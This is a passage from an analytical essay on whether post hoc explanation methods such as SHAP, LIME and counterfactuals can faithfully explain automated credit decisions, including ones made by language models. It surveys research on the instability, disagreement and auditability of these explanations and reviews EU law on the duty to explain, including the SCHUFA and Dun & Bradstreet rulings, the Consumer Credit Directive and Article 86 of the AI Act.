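Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model the question itself. To find out whether a feature matters near the query, one can try *n* random values of it within a distance *δ* and see whether the output changes. If the model is Lipschitz with rate *L*, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects an effect of size *ε* with a probability of at least

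1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five runs of the model are enough to detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features at the same settings, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

Our applicant's question takes much less computation to answer, because the lender can learn whether an income of 42 would be enough by running the model once. A list of SHAP values takes more runs and answers the question less reliably, so a tool that let applicants try out changes would probably serve them better. But each run gives the decision for only one set of inputs. Trying incomes of 42, 60 and 80 wouldn't reveal the cap at 100, and since the lender's decisions change in steps, no Lipschitz limit rules out an unexpected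 change at an untested income.

### Different mechanisms, same explanation

A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it must produce the same explanation for two networks that always give the same outputs for the same inputs, apart from random variation in sampling.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require that each feature get the same credit in any two networks that compute the same function. They call this axiom implementation invariance. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 computes the same function as one that multiplies by 6 and then by 1. Training can arrive at different internal settings for accidental reasons, such as the starting values, and they argue that these accidents shouldn't affect the credit. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025)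 analyses larger networks of this kind, whose internal representations can change continuously while the output stays the same. These networks can still differ in how sensitive they are to noise.

The mechanism also matters when someone modifies the model. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two systems that do addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Both give the same answers with the same confidence, but one looks them up in a table and the other applies a single rule. Changing an entry in the table needn't affect any other answer, while changing the rule affects many at once. A lender that adjusts its model to correct one type of decision might also change thousands of others, and black-box explanations of the old model can't show whether it will.

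Looking inside a model can quickly reveal differences that its inputs and outputs don't show. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built two small networks with identical input-output behaviour, one with feedback between its units and one without. No number of input-output trials gave any evidence about which was which, but recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. In another experiment, two training runs of the same language model differed only in their random seeds and reached 99% and 97% accuracy on a task, but one used a single attention head, a component that moves information between words, and the other used five.

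Evidence from inside a model can be ambiguous too. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites a finding that several algorithms can fit one internal circuit and several circuits can implement one algorithm. Still, differences in mechanism matter for any claim about how a model reaches its output, such as a claim that it infers an applicant's sex from other data as a step in computing a score.

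### Explaining language models that make decisions

A firm can also give a language model an applicant's details as text and ask for a score. Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future research, so their theorems don't formally cover this case. But language models can represent very complicated functions, so there is little reason to expect local explanations to be more informative for them than for the models the theorems cover.

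AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, tested three small open language models from 2024 on Lending Club loans described by 21 features. The models, which had no training on the loans, estimated the probability that a borrower would repay. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.61 and 0.67, while LightGBM, a gradient boosting model trained on the data, scored 0.73.

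The SHAP values also differed. Gemma and Llama relied most on the loan's grade, which ranked last of the ten features listed for LightGBM, while LightGBM gave much more weight to the length of the loan. Even with a comparatively efficient version of SHAP, each explanation took about 440 runs of the model, or about 110,000 for the 250 loans examined.

AlMarri and colleagues also asked the language models whether each feature helps or hurts an application. All three answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio hurts, but Gemma's SHAP values suggested that a high ratio raised its estimate of repayment. AlMarri and colleagues take such mismatches as a warning against trusting a model's explanations of itself. That seems right, but given Bilodeau and colleagues' results, the SHAP values aren't a reliable standard either. A more direct test would be to raise the ratio in some of the loan files,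 keep everything else the same, and run Gemma again.

*Shapley in Context* (2026) is more optimistic. It calls a version of Shapley values a reliable tool for explaining how language models process financial text, because it preserves certain axioms, and lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation. The axioms ensure that the attributions add up to the risk score, but not that rewriting a sentence with a high attribution would lower the risk.

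Long documents make the problem harder. According to *Focus-LIME* (2026), they create very large neighbourhoods, which can make explanations unfaithful. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles inputs with about 1,000 parts by looking for combinations that matter together. On long inputs, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately. It assumes that only a few combinations matter. The theorems suggest that this kind of restriction on the model is necessary, but the assumption has to be true of the model being explained.

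Many firms can use the best language models only through a supplier's interface, and must pay for each run. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) reduces the cost by running the supplier's closed model once, then using a smaller open model to calculate how much each part of the input contributed to the closed model's answer. The explanation therefore describes the smaller model's behaviour. It reveals something about the model that made the decision only if the two models respond similarly to changes in the input, which a single run can't establish.

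Finally, language models often give different answers to the same input. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that Shapley values rely on a model always giving the same output for the same input, whereas firms usually run language models with deliberate randomness. If the answer changes after someone deletes a sentence from the input, the randomness may have caused the change. A firm can average over many runs, which multiplies the computation required, or switch off the randomness, in which case it explains a slightly different system from the one that made the decision.

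## Would another run, method or checker give the same explanation?

The explanation of a decision can vary even when the model always gives the applicant the same output. SHAP and LIME usually rely on random samples, so running the same software twice can produce two different lists of reasons. Another method may produce a third list, and the lender chooses the method and its settings. The applicant receives only one list, so they can't tell how easily it could have been different.

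### Running SHAP again

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, describe one applicant from German Credit, a public data set of about 1,000 loan applicants. A neural network gave this applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. In one run, SHAP's top three features were the loan amount, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan. In another run on the same network and application, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. An applicant trying to get a better decision next time would act differently depending on which list they received.

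To find out how common this is, Hwang and colleagues kept each model fixed and ran SHAP five times per case, with a different seed each time. The seed is the number that determines a computer's random choices. Each run used 100 reference cases, a sample size common in SHAP's own tutorials. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations to compare for each case. The table shows how often the pairs differed for one type of neural network. Give Me Some Credit, the largest of the three data sets, has 45,000 borrowers and ten features.

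| Data set | Pairs with a different top feature | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 49% |

The attributions themselves hardly moved between runs. The order probably changed because several features had attributions of almost the same size.

The loan example shows how this happens. Suppose 52% of the lender's reference data are people who earn 28 and owe 3, and 48% are people who earn 45 and owe 9. As before, debt is the only reason when we compare our applicant with the first group, and income is the only reason when we compare them with the second. With all the reference data, debt gets −0.52 and income −0.48. But if the software draws 100 of these people at random, income outweighs debt in about 31% of runs. With 1,600 people, this falls to about 5%.

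More reference cases helped in the experiments too. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 cases to 19% with 1,600. More cases take longer to compute. With 100 cases, explaining 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion, 1,600 cases would take under three minutes per borrower, which seems practical at least for refusals that someone disputes.

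Replacing the random sample with 100 typical profiles that summarise the data also made repeated runs much more alike, but it changed whom SHAP compared each borrower with. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations based on typical profiles had a different top three from the explanation based on all the training data, compared with only 6% of those based on random samples. An explanation can therefore be highly repeatable and still rest on a different comparison from the one the lender intended.

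Explanations of confident predictions aren't always stable either. On the Give Me Some Credit data set, they sometimes varied more than explanations of uncertain predictions. Retraining the model also changes explanations, and on the smaller data sets it generally changed them more than rerunning SHAP did.

### Explaining a nearly identical applicant

Earlier research looked at what happens when the case itself changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured instability as

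instability at *x* = the largest value of ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖ for any *x*′ close to *x*

Here *e*(*x*) is the list of attributions for case *x*, and the double bars stand for distance. A high value means a small change in the case can produce a large change in the explanation.

One study trained random forests on standard data sets and searched around each test case for the neighbour with the most different explanation. LIME and SHAP gave considerably different explanations for some pairs of extremely similar cases. Adding a little noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed the model's confidence but sometimes changed LIME's explanations dramatically. LIME and SHAP were both stable for a simple linear classifier.

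These results show the worst case rather than the typical one, because the search looked for the worst neighbour. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also didn't measure how much the explanation of an unchanged case varied between runs, so some of the instability may be sampling noise.

Sometimes an explanation should change between similar cases. The example lender refuses two people who each owe 8, one earning 25 and the other 24. The first only has to reduce the debt to 5, but the second must also earn slightly more, so giving them the same advice would be wrong. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this problem themselves, and suggest that the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for faults wants to see every influence on the output, however erratic, while someone studying what the data describes wants only the stable ones.

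For smooth models, there is a mathematical limit on instability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for SmoothGrad and a version of LIME without bins, two cases' explanations can differ by at most

(steepest gradient of the model / 2*σ*) × distance between the cases

where *σ* is the typical size of the random alterations. Doubling *σ* halves the limit, though wider alterations also make an explanation less local. The result gives no protection for the example lender's model, or for most models built from decision trees, because their outputs jump from one value to another.

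### Using a different method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy contributed to the denial in one explanation and counted against it in another.

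Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both. If one method ranks income, debt and age in that order, and another ranks debt, income and age, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is ⅓.

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, which makes 15 pairs. They used enough samples that adding more no longer changed the explanations much, so random noise can't account for most of the disagreement. One model was a neural network that used seven features to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to rank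 low by the other. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. Agreement was much better when LIME and Kernel SHAP explained image classifications using the same patches of each image, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings.

Some methods disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a risk score adds 2 points for each missed payment and 1 point for each open account, and a borrower has one missed payment and ten accounts. The gradient method ranks missed payments first, because one more would add the most points. A method that multiplies the gradient by the borrower's value ranks accounts first, because they contribute 10 points and the missed payment only 2. Both rankings are correct. Krishna and colleagues found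 consistently strong disagreement between these two methods, which fits Han and colleagues' argument that each method is accurate for its own neighbourhood and its own target. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't prove that either method has failed, but it does mean that the phrase "the main reason for your refusal" is incomplete unless it specifies how the reasons were ranked.

Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers, data scientists and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS predictions, and in 68% of responses, participants said the two mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to pick one, their main reasons were that the method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that the explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP were better suited to tabular data (23%).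 Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% described no way of resolving them, and 14% used a measure such as fidelity.

The sample is small, but choosing between explanations by intuition is worrying. An explanation is most useful when it reveals something unexpected, like the snow behind the wolves in the husky experiment, and an analyst who prefers the more plausible explanation may discard the useful one.

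Developers can also try to prevent disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models for agreement between methods as well as for accuracy. This could spare users some confusion, but if a model was trained to make two methods agree, their agreement is weak evidence that either explanation is useful.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

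In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that this variation makes post hoc explanations unsuitable for disputes. In their account, a refused applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the lender has an incentive to provide one that offers no grounds for a challenge.

Opposed interests alone need not make an explanation useless. Courts can sometimes catch witnesses who would prefer to lie, because there are facts to check their testimony against. Bordt and colleagues think there is no such fact about why a complicated model made a decision. One can measure how the model's output changes with each input, how far a case is from the border between approval and refusal, and how its result differs from other people's. Each explanation method summarises some of these measurements, and nothing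 in the model determines which summary is the true reason. Testing can rule out absurd methods, such as one whose results don't depend on the model, but it can't settle which of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

Someone therefore has to choose, and it is normally the lender. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the result:

- **The method.** LIME, DiCE (a program for generating counterfactuals) and two versions of SHAP gave clearly different attributions for the same person and the same model. Even a single type of explanation can leave many options: on German Credit, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals.
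- **Its settings.** These include LIME's neighbourhood width and the measure of distance used for counterfactuals.
- **The decision model.** A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes patients, but their SHAP values could differ even for patients about whom they agreed. In another test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a typical German Credit applicant under gradient boosting also worked under logistic regression.
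- **The reference data.** In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of with their own group moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to the other.

A lender can defend any of these choices on ordinary technical grounds, so it can pick a convenient explanation without saying anything false. Researchers have also shown that a biased model can be made to produce explanations that look harmless. An outsider may not even notice from the explanations that a model is useless. On a breast cancer data set, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

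The argument is most convincing for ranked lists of reasons. It is weaker for counterfactuals, since anyone who can run the model can check whether one is true. The lender can't make a false counterfactual true, though if there are 100 true ones, it still chooses which of them the applicant hears about.

A regulator could also limit the lender's choices by prescribing the method, settings and reference data before anyone applies for a loan. The lender could still choose its decision model, which also affects the explanations. The experiments show how much lenders could influence the explanations, but not how often they abuse that freedom.

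Bordt and colleagues limit their conclusion to disputes. When a developer uses explanations to find faults in a model, everyone involved wants to find them, and differing explanations help because each may suggest something new to check. The developer can test each suggestion by running the model, so a misleading explanation wastes some time but needn't determine a decision. Bordt and colleagues see similar value in scientific research and, to a degree, in medical diagnosis, where a system's makers and the doctors who use it want the same result. Even in these settings, people have to do the checking, and many of the practitioners in the disagreement study had no clear way to do it.

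### How many cases would an auditor need?

Applicants who don't trust a lender could pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases this would take. Their auditor, who could be a regulator or a group of applicants, sees a random sample of cases with the decision and explanation for each. The auditor can't submit new cases or look inside the model.

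In their framework, an explanation consists of a region *R* around the case and a simple rule *g* that is supposed to give the same decisions as the model *f* within that region. An anchor has this form, and they interpret LIME and gradient methods in a similar way. The auditor wants to know how often the rule is wrong:

local loss = probability that *g*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′), for a random person *x*′ in the region *R*

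The auditor sets a tolerance *γ*, such as 5%, and estimates the share of explanations whose local loss is at least *γ*. If a lender's explanations were unrelated to its model, this share would be high.

We can test an explanation only on the people it covers. Suppose the lender tells our applicant that it refuses everyone with an income below 40 and a debt above 5, and a fifth of all applicants fit this description. A sample of 1,000 will include about 200 of them, and a single approval among them would disprove the claim. Now suppose the explanation covers only people with almost exactly the same income and debt as our applicant, or one applicant in 100,000. The sample will probably include no one else like that, so we couldn't use it to disprove anything the lender claimed about them.

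Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of the population in the smallest region the locality, *λ*. They prove that some auditor can succeed with a number of cases that is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

1/*ε*₂² + 1/(*λ* × *γ*² × *ε*₁²)

where *ε*₁ is the acceptable relative error in the tolerance and *ε*₂ is the acceptable error in the estimated share. When *λ* is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of cases needed. They also prove that no auditor can do much better in general. One might hope to combine a little evidence from each of many regions, but they construct models for which a few cases per region reveal nothing at all about whether the explanations are accurate.

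An explanation that uses many features can cover very few people. If it covers a tenth of the population on each of ten unrelated features, its region contains one person in ten billion. In an artificial example with *d* features, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that any linear explanation of certain cases must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data, which is less than one case in a billion with 20 features.

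A lender can always make an explanation more accurate by shrinking the region around the applicant that it covers. If the region contains only the applicant, the local loss is zero, but the explanation reveals nothing except the decision. An explanation that covers a smaller region is therefore harder for anyone else to check.

This result has limits. Anchors for tables with few features often cover enough people to audit. SHAP doesn't fit the framework, because a SHAP value doesn't come with a region or rule that an auditor could test. The lower bound also concerns the worst case. Every auditor will fail on some combination of model and explanations, but a particular lender's may be easier to check. Even then, passing the audit wouldn't be enough to earn trust, since explanations can match the model and still mislead people.

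Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of applicants can't guarantee that explanations are genuine, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Being able to submit cases already helps a lot, because the auditor can create 1,000 random applications inside the region and run them all, even if such applications are rare in practice. If the rule is right every time, the same 0.3% limit applies as for a random sample of real applicants.

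### Making explanations easier to repeat and check

The simplest safeguard is to fix the seed, so that the software makes the same random choices each time. The lender should do this before it sees any results, or it could try several seeds and keep the explanation it prefers. But Hwang and colleagues warn that Kernel SHAP's seed setting doesn't control all the randomness when there are too many combinations of features to test. More importantly, a fixed seed hides the variation instead of reducing it. The German Credit applicant would always get the same three reasons, but another seed would have given three others.

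It is more informative to report several runs. Hwang and colleagues did this for the same applicant:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan amount | 0.042 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Length of loan | 0.020 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

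Under one proposed test, a feature is stable if it is in the top three in at least four of the five runs. None of this applicant's features qualifies, so an honest lender would report that its SHAP runs can't identify the three main reasons. The median applicant in the data set had three stable features, which suggests that a lender could use this test to find the cases that need more computation or a different kind of explanation.

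The stability of an explanation also depends on the decision model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores explanations for stability, with higher scores being more stable. On the German Credit dataset, LIME's explanations scored 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM. A lender choosing between two models that predict about equally well could take this difference into account.

Disclosing the method, its settings and the reference data lets another analyst with access to the model repeat the calculation and see how much each choice matters. Recipients without access to the model can learn what the lender compared them with, but they can't verify the numbers.

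Lenders could also report each explanation's fidelity on a stated set of cases. This would expose a surrogate that fits badly, but explanations that give different reasons can score equally well. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that dividing numerical features into ranges before explaining a random forest changed LIME's attributions while barely changing its reported fit. Publishing only the fit would hide such a change, so lenders should report stability as well.

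Cryptography can help check some of this without revealing the model. In *ExpProof* (2025), the lender commits to one model, so it can't quietly use another for some applicants. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. In this case, the proof shows that the lender ran an agreed version of LIME on the committed model. This would stop a lender from making up explanations, but people still have to agree on the version of LIME, and a correctly computed explanation can still be unstable or uninformative.

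Direct query access is probably the most useful safeguard, because it lets an examiner choose which inputs to test. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats different groups. An examiner who could also read the source code and training data could check whether the lender ran its explanation method properly, but not whether it chose the right one.

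Ignoring the explanations altogether seems to go too far if the complaint is that the lender gave an applicant false or incomplete reasons. Suppose the lender told our applicant only that their debt was too high. An ombudsman could resubmit the application with a debt of 5, and the model would approve it, so the stated reason is true. The model would also approve the application with the original debt and an income of 40, which shows that the lender left out income as a reason.

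## What does European law ask an explanation to do?

A lender might tell an applicant only about the debt when income was also a reason for its decision. Whether this breaks the law depends on what the lender was required to explain. EU law contains three main duties to explain automated decisions about individuals, and none of them mentions LIME, SHAP or any other method.

| Duty | Who owes it | When | What the explanation covers | Applies from |
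|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation in charge of the data processing | A decision based solely on automated processing has legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, its significance and its likely consequences | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the AI system | A decision with such effects rests on a high-risk system's output, and the person thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
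| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The creditor | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |

### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A firm can still make them in some situations, such as when a contract requires it, but the person can then give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

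The regulation mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, so scholars disagreed about whether the right existed. On the narrow reading, a general description of the system is enough, because Article 15 uses almost the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which cover notices that firms give when they collect data, before there is any decision to explain. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell adopted this reading in 2017 and proposed that firms could provide counterfactuals even without a binding duty. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, also read Articles 13 to 15 as a right to information rather than to a detailed explanation. The broad reading starts from Article 22, on the grounds that people can't contest a decision without knowing why it went against them.

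*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that courts were also divided. An Amsterdam appeal court required firms to disclose only aggregate weights, which show how much each factor counts across all cases, and an Austrian court took a similar view. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, thought people should get both these weights and the reasons for their own result.

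The difference would matter to our applicant. Every customer could get the same letter saying "Income counts for 60% and debt for 40%", and our applicant wouldn't learn from it that a debt of 5 or an income of 40 was enough.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

Two judgments of the Court of Justice have since settled much of this. The first, in December 2023 (C-634/21), concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

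The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the lender would have had to explain a score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed no explanation.

The ruling puts the duty to explain on the firm that can run the model, and every method in the earlier sections requires running it. But it also splits the explanation of a refusal between the agency and the lender, so a counterfactual for the score may not show what would get the loan approved. Suppose an agency gives someone a score of 58 and tells them that paying off a debt would raise it to 64. If the lender's cut-off is 65, they would still be refused after paying off the debt, and the agency may not know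 the cut-off.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what the firm must explain

The second judgment, in February 2025 (C-203/22), arose from a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian operator turned down a customer, CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK had a good credit score and wanted to know what had happened. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving CK neither meaningful information about the logic involved nor a sufficient reason why it couldn't.

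CK then had to get the ruling enforced, and the Vienna administrative court had to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, lists what the Vienna court had in mind:

- the data behind each factor in the score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
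- the intervals within which different data receive the same value;
- other people's scores under the same rule, from six months before CK's score to six months after it.

This is close to what an auditor would want. The intervals would show whether a slightly higher income made any difference, and the other scores could show whether Dun & Bradstreet had treated CK like everyone else.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much explanation the GDPR required. The Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so that CK can understand which personal data the firm used and how. CDBF reads this as a genuine right to an explanation, which largely ends the old dispute over whether the GDPR grants one. Aggregate weights alone now seem insufficient, because they don't show how the firm used one person's data.

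The Court held that a firm can't comply just by sending the person a complicated formula or algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a firm could instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the explanation must fit the individual case and let the person check that the data are accurate and that the firm processed them lawfully.

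The judgment also limits what firms can keep secret. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person can see. An applicant may therefore never see the formula, but a judge or regulator might, and could then check the firm's explanation against it.

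### Can an approximation state what was "actually applied"?

The Court's wording is a problem for local surrogates because, as Leonelli objected, the firm didn't use the surrogates to make the decision. A letter presenting LIME's formula as the principle behind the lender's decision would be false.

The Court rejected full descriptions as unsuitable, so it can't have meant that an explanation must be complete. I think the judgment is best read as allowing an explanation to leave out detail but not to misstate what the model did. The judgment doesn't discuss surrogates, so national courts will have to decide how much inaccuracy to accept.

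Under this reading, a lender could still use LIME to look for likely reasons, as long as it checked them on the decision model before putting them in a letter. If LIME suggests that a late payment mattered, the lender can rerun the model without the late payment. The lender can then make a true statement about the model, such as "Without the late payment in March, your score would have been 71 instead of 58", which is also useful to a customer who in fact made that payment on time.

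Exact SHAP values are correct, but they explain little about how the lender used the data. Our applicant could learn from equal values for income and debt that both mattered, but not that the limits are 40 and 5. The choice of SHAP version also matters legally, because conditional SHAP can give a share to a feature the model ignores. An explanation based on it could therefore name data the firm didn't use in the decision. The Court said people should be able to find out exactly which data the firm used.

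An anchor can come close to a principle. For example, "We refuse everyone with an income below 40 and a debt above 5" is the part of the lender's rule that affected the applicant. But the usual search might choose a shorter anchor, "debt above 5", which is not a rule that the lender follows.

Counterfactuals are the explanations most likely to meet the Court's standard, because the Court suggested something very similar and a firm can verify them by running the model. But the Court didn't say that a single counterfactual is always enough, and one that mentions only debt wouldn't reveal that the lender also used the applicant's income. It would be much safer for the lender to provide a list of the data it used and several counterfactuals it has tested. The lender can write the list without an explanation method, because it knows what data it fed into the model.

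The lender must also test the model that made the decision. A customer may ask for an explanation months after a refusal, when the lender has already retrained its model. Running the new model would show what the lender would decide now, so the lender has to keep the old version and the data it used. Methods that query a smaller substitute for a supplier's closed model have a similar weakness, because the lender didn't use the substitute to decide anyone's application.

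Legal experts haven't endorsed any particular technique. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal scholars what they thought of explanations from current methods and what they expected from them. The results were mixed, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) examined what several areas of European and German law require of explanations, including data protection, fiduciary duties and product liability. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that existing methods don't fully provide them, particularly correctness and estimates of confidence in the explanation. A method that is adequate for a product safety file may therefore not suit a letter to a customer.

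### Consumer credit since November 2026

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies more widely than Article 22 of the GDPR because it covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The creditor owes the borrower an explanation, so a lender that buys its scores must learn enough about them to explain them. Borrowers can also give their view and ask for a review. The directive works through national laws, which had to apply from 20 November 2026.

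The law is less clear about what the explanation must contain. Górski points out that explaining the "logic" could mean anything from stating that the lender used AI to providing a full set of formulas. Because the wording resembles the GDPR's, he treats the GDPR as an important guide to what it means. If courts agree, "the procedure and principles actually applied" will probably become the standard for consumer credit too.

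The creditor also has to explain how the automated processing affected the decision, which none of the methods discussed so far can fully show. If a model recommends refusal and a loan officer then refuses, the borrower may want to know whether the officer would have approved the loan without the recommendation. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search can't answer this because they test only the model, and the officer can't be tested thousands of times as the model can. The creditor would need other evidence, such as the officer's notes or figures on how often staff overrule the model.

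### Article 86 and the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

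Probing a model cannot by itself establish the system's role in the decision, because that depends on how the organisation works. An attribution, anchor or counterfactual could help explain the main elements. Because only the main elements are required, the deployer can leave out minor factors. But our applicant's income and debt would presumably both count as main elements, so the letter that mentioned only debt would fail this requirement too. CDBF thinks the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could guide the interpretation of Article 86.

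Article 86 may rarely matter for ordinary consumer loans, because paragraph 3 limits it to cases where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. This is persuasive for loans the directive covers, but the directive doesn't cover mortgages. If a bank employee relies on a score to refuse a mortgage but exercises some real judgement, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply either, so the applicant would probably have to rely on Article 86.

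Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since its original date of 2 August 2026, although legislators changed much of the Act's timetable that year. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. Its official text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *Article 86* page, which uses the amended act, places Article 86 among the remedies in Chapter IX, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't postpone that chapter. The law firm note Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that duties the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

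The delay still causes two difficulties. Section 1 of Chapter III includes Article 6, which determines when a system in Annex III counts as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies, so there is nothing to explain until December 2027. The better reading is probably that the legislators postponed the duties in those sections, as the recital describes them, without suspending a definition used elsewhere in the act. But I expect someone to try the argument.

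The second, practical difficulty is that for 16 months, deployers owe people explanations while their suppliers have no duty under the AI Act to give them guidance on interpreting a system's output. Article 13 requires suppliers to include this guidance in the instructions for use they give deployers, but it is in Section 2, so it is among the postponed rules.

The changes to the AI Act did not alter Article 22 of the GDPR. Apart from two provisions on special uses of data, the amended act doesn't affect the GDPR. But the European Commission's package of November 2025, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a way to cut compliance costs, also proposed separate amendments to the GDPR. One would change Article 22 to allow a firm to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*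 (2026), the member states agreed their position on the data protection changes only on 21 October 2026, and negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. Article 22 stays as it is until those negotiations end.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

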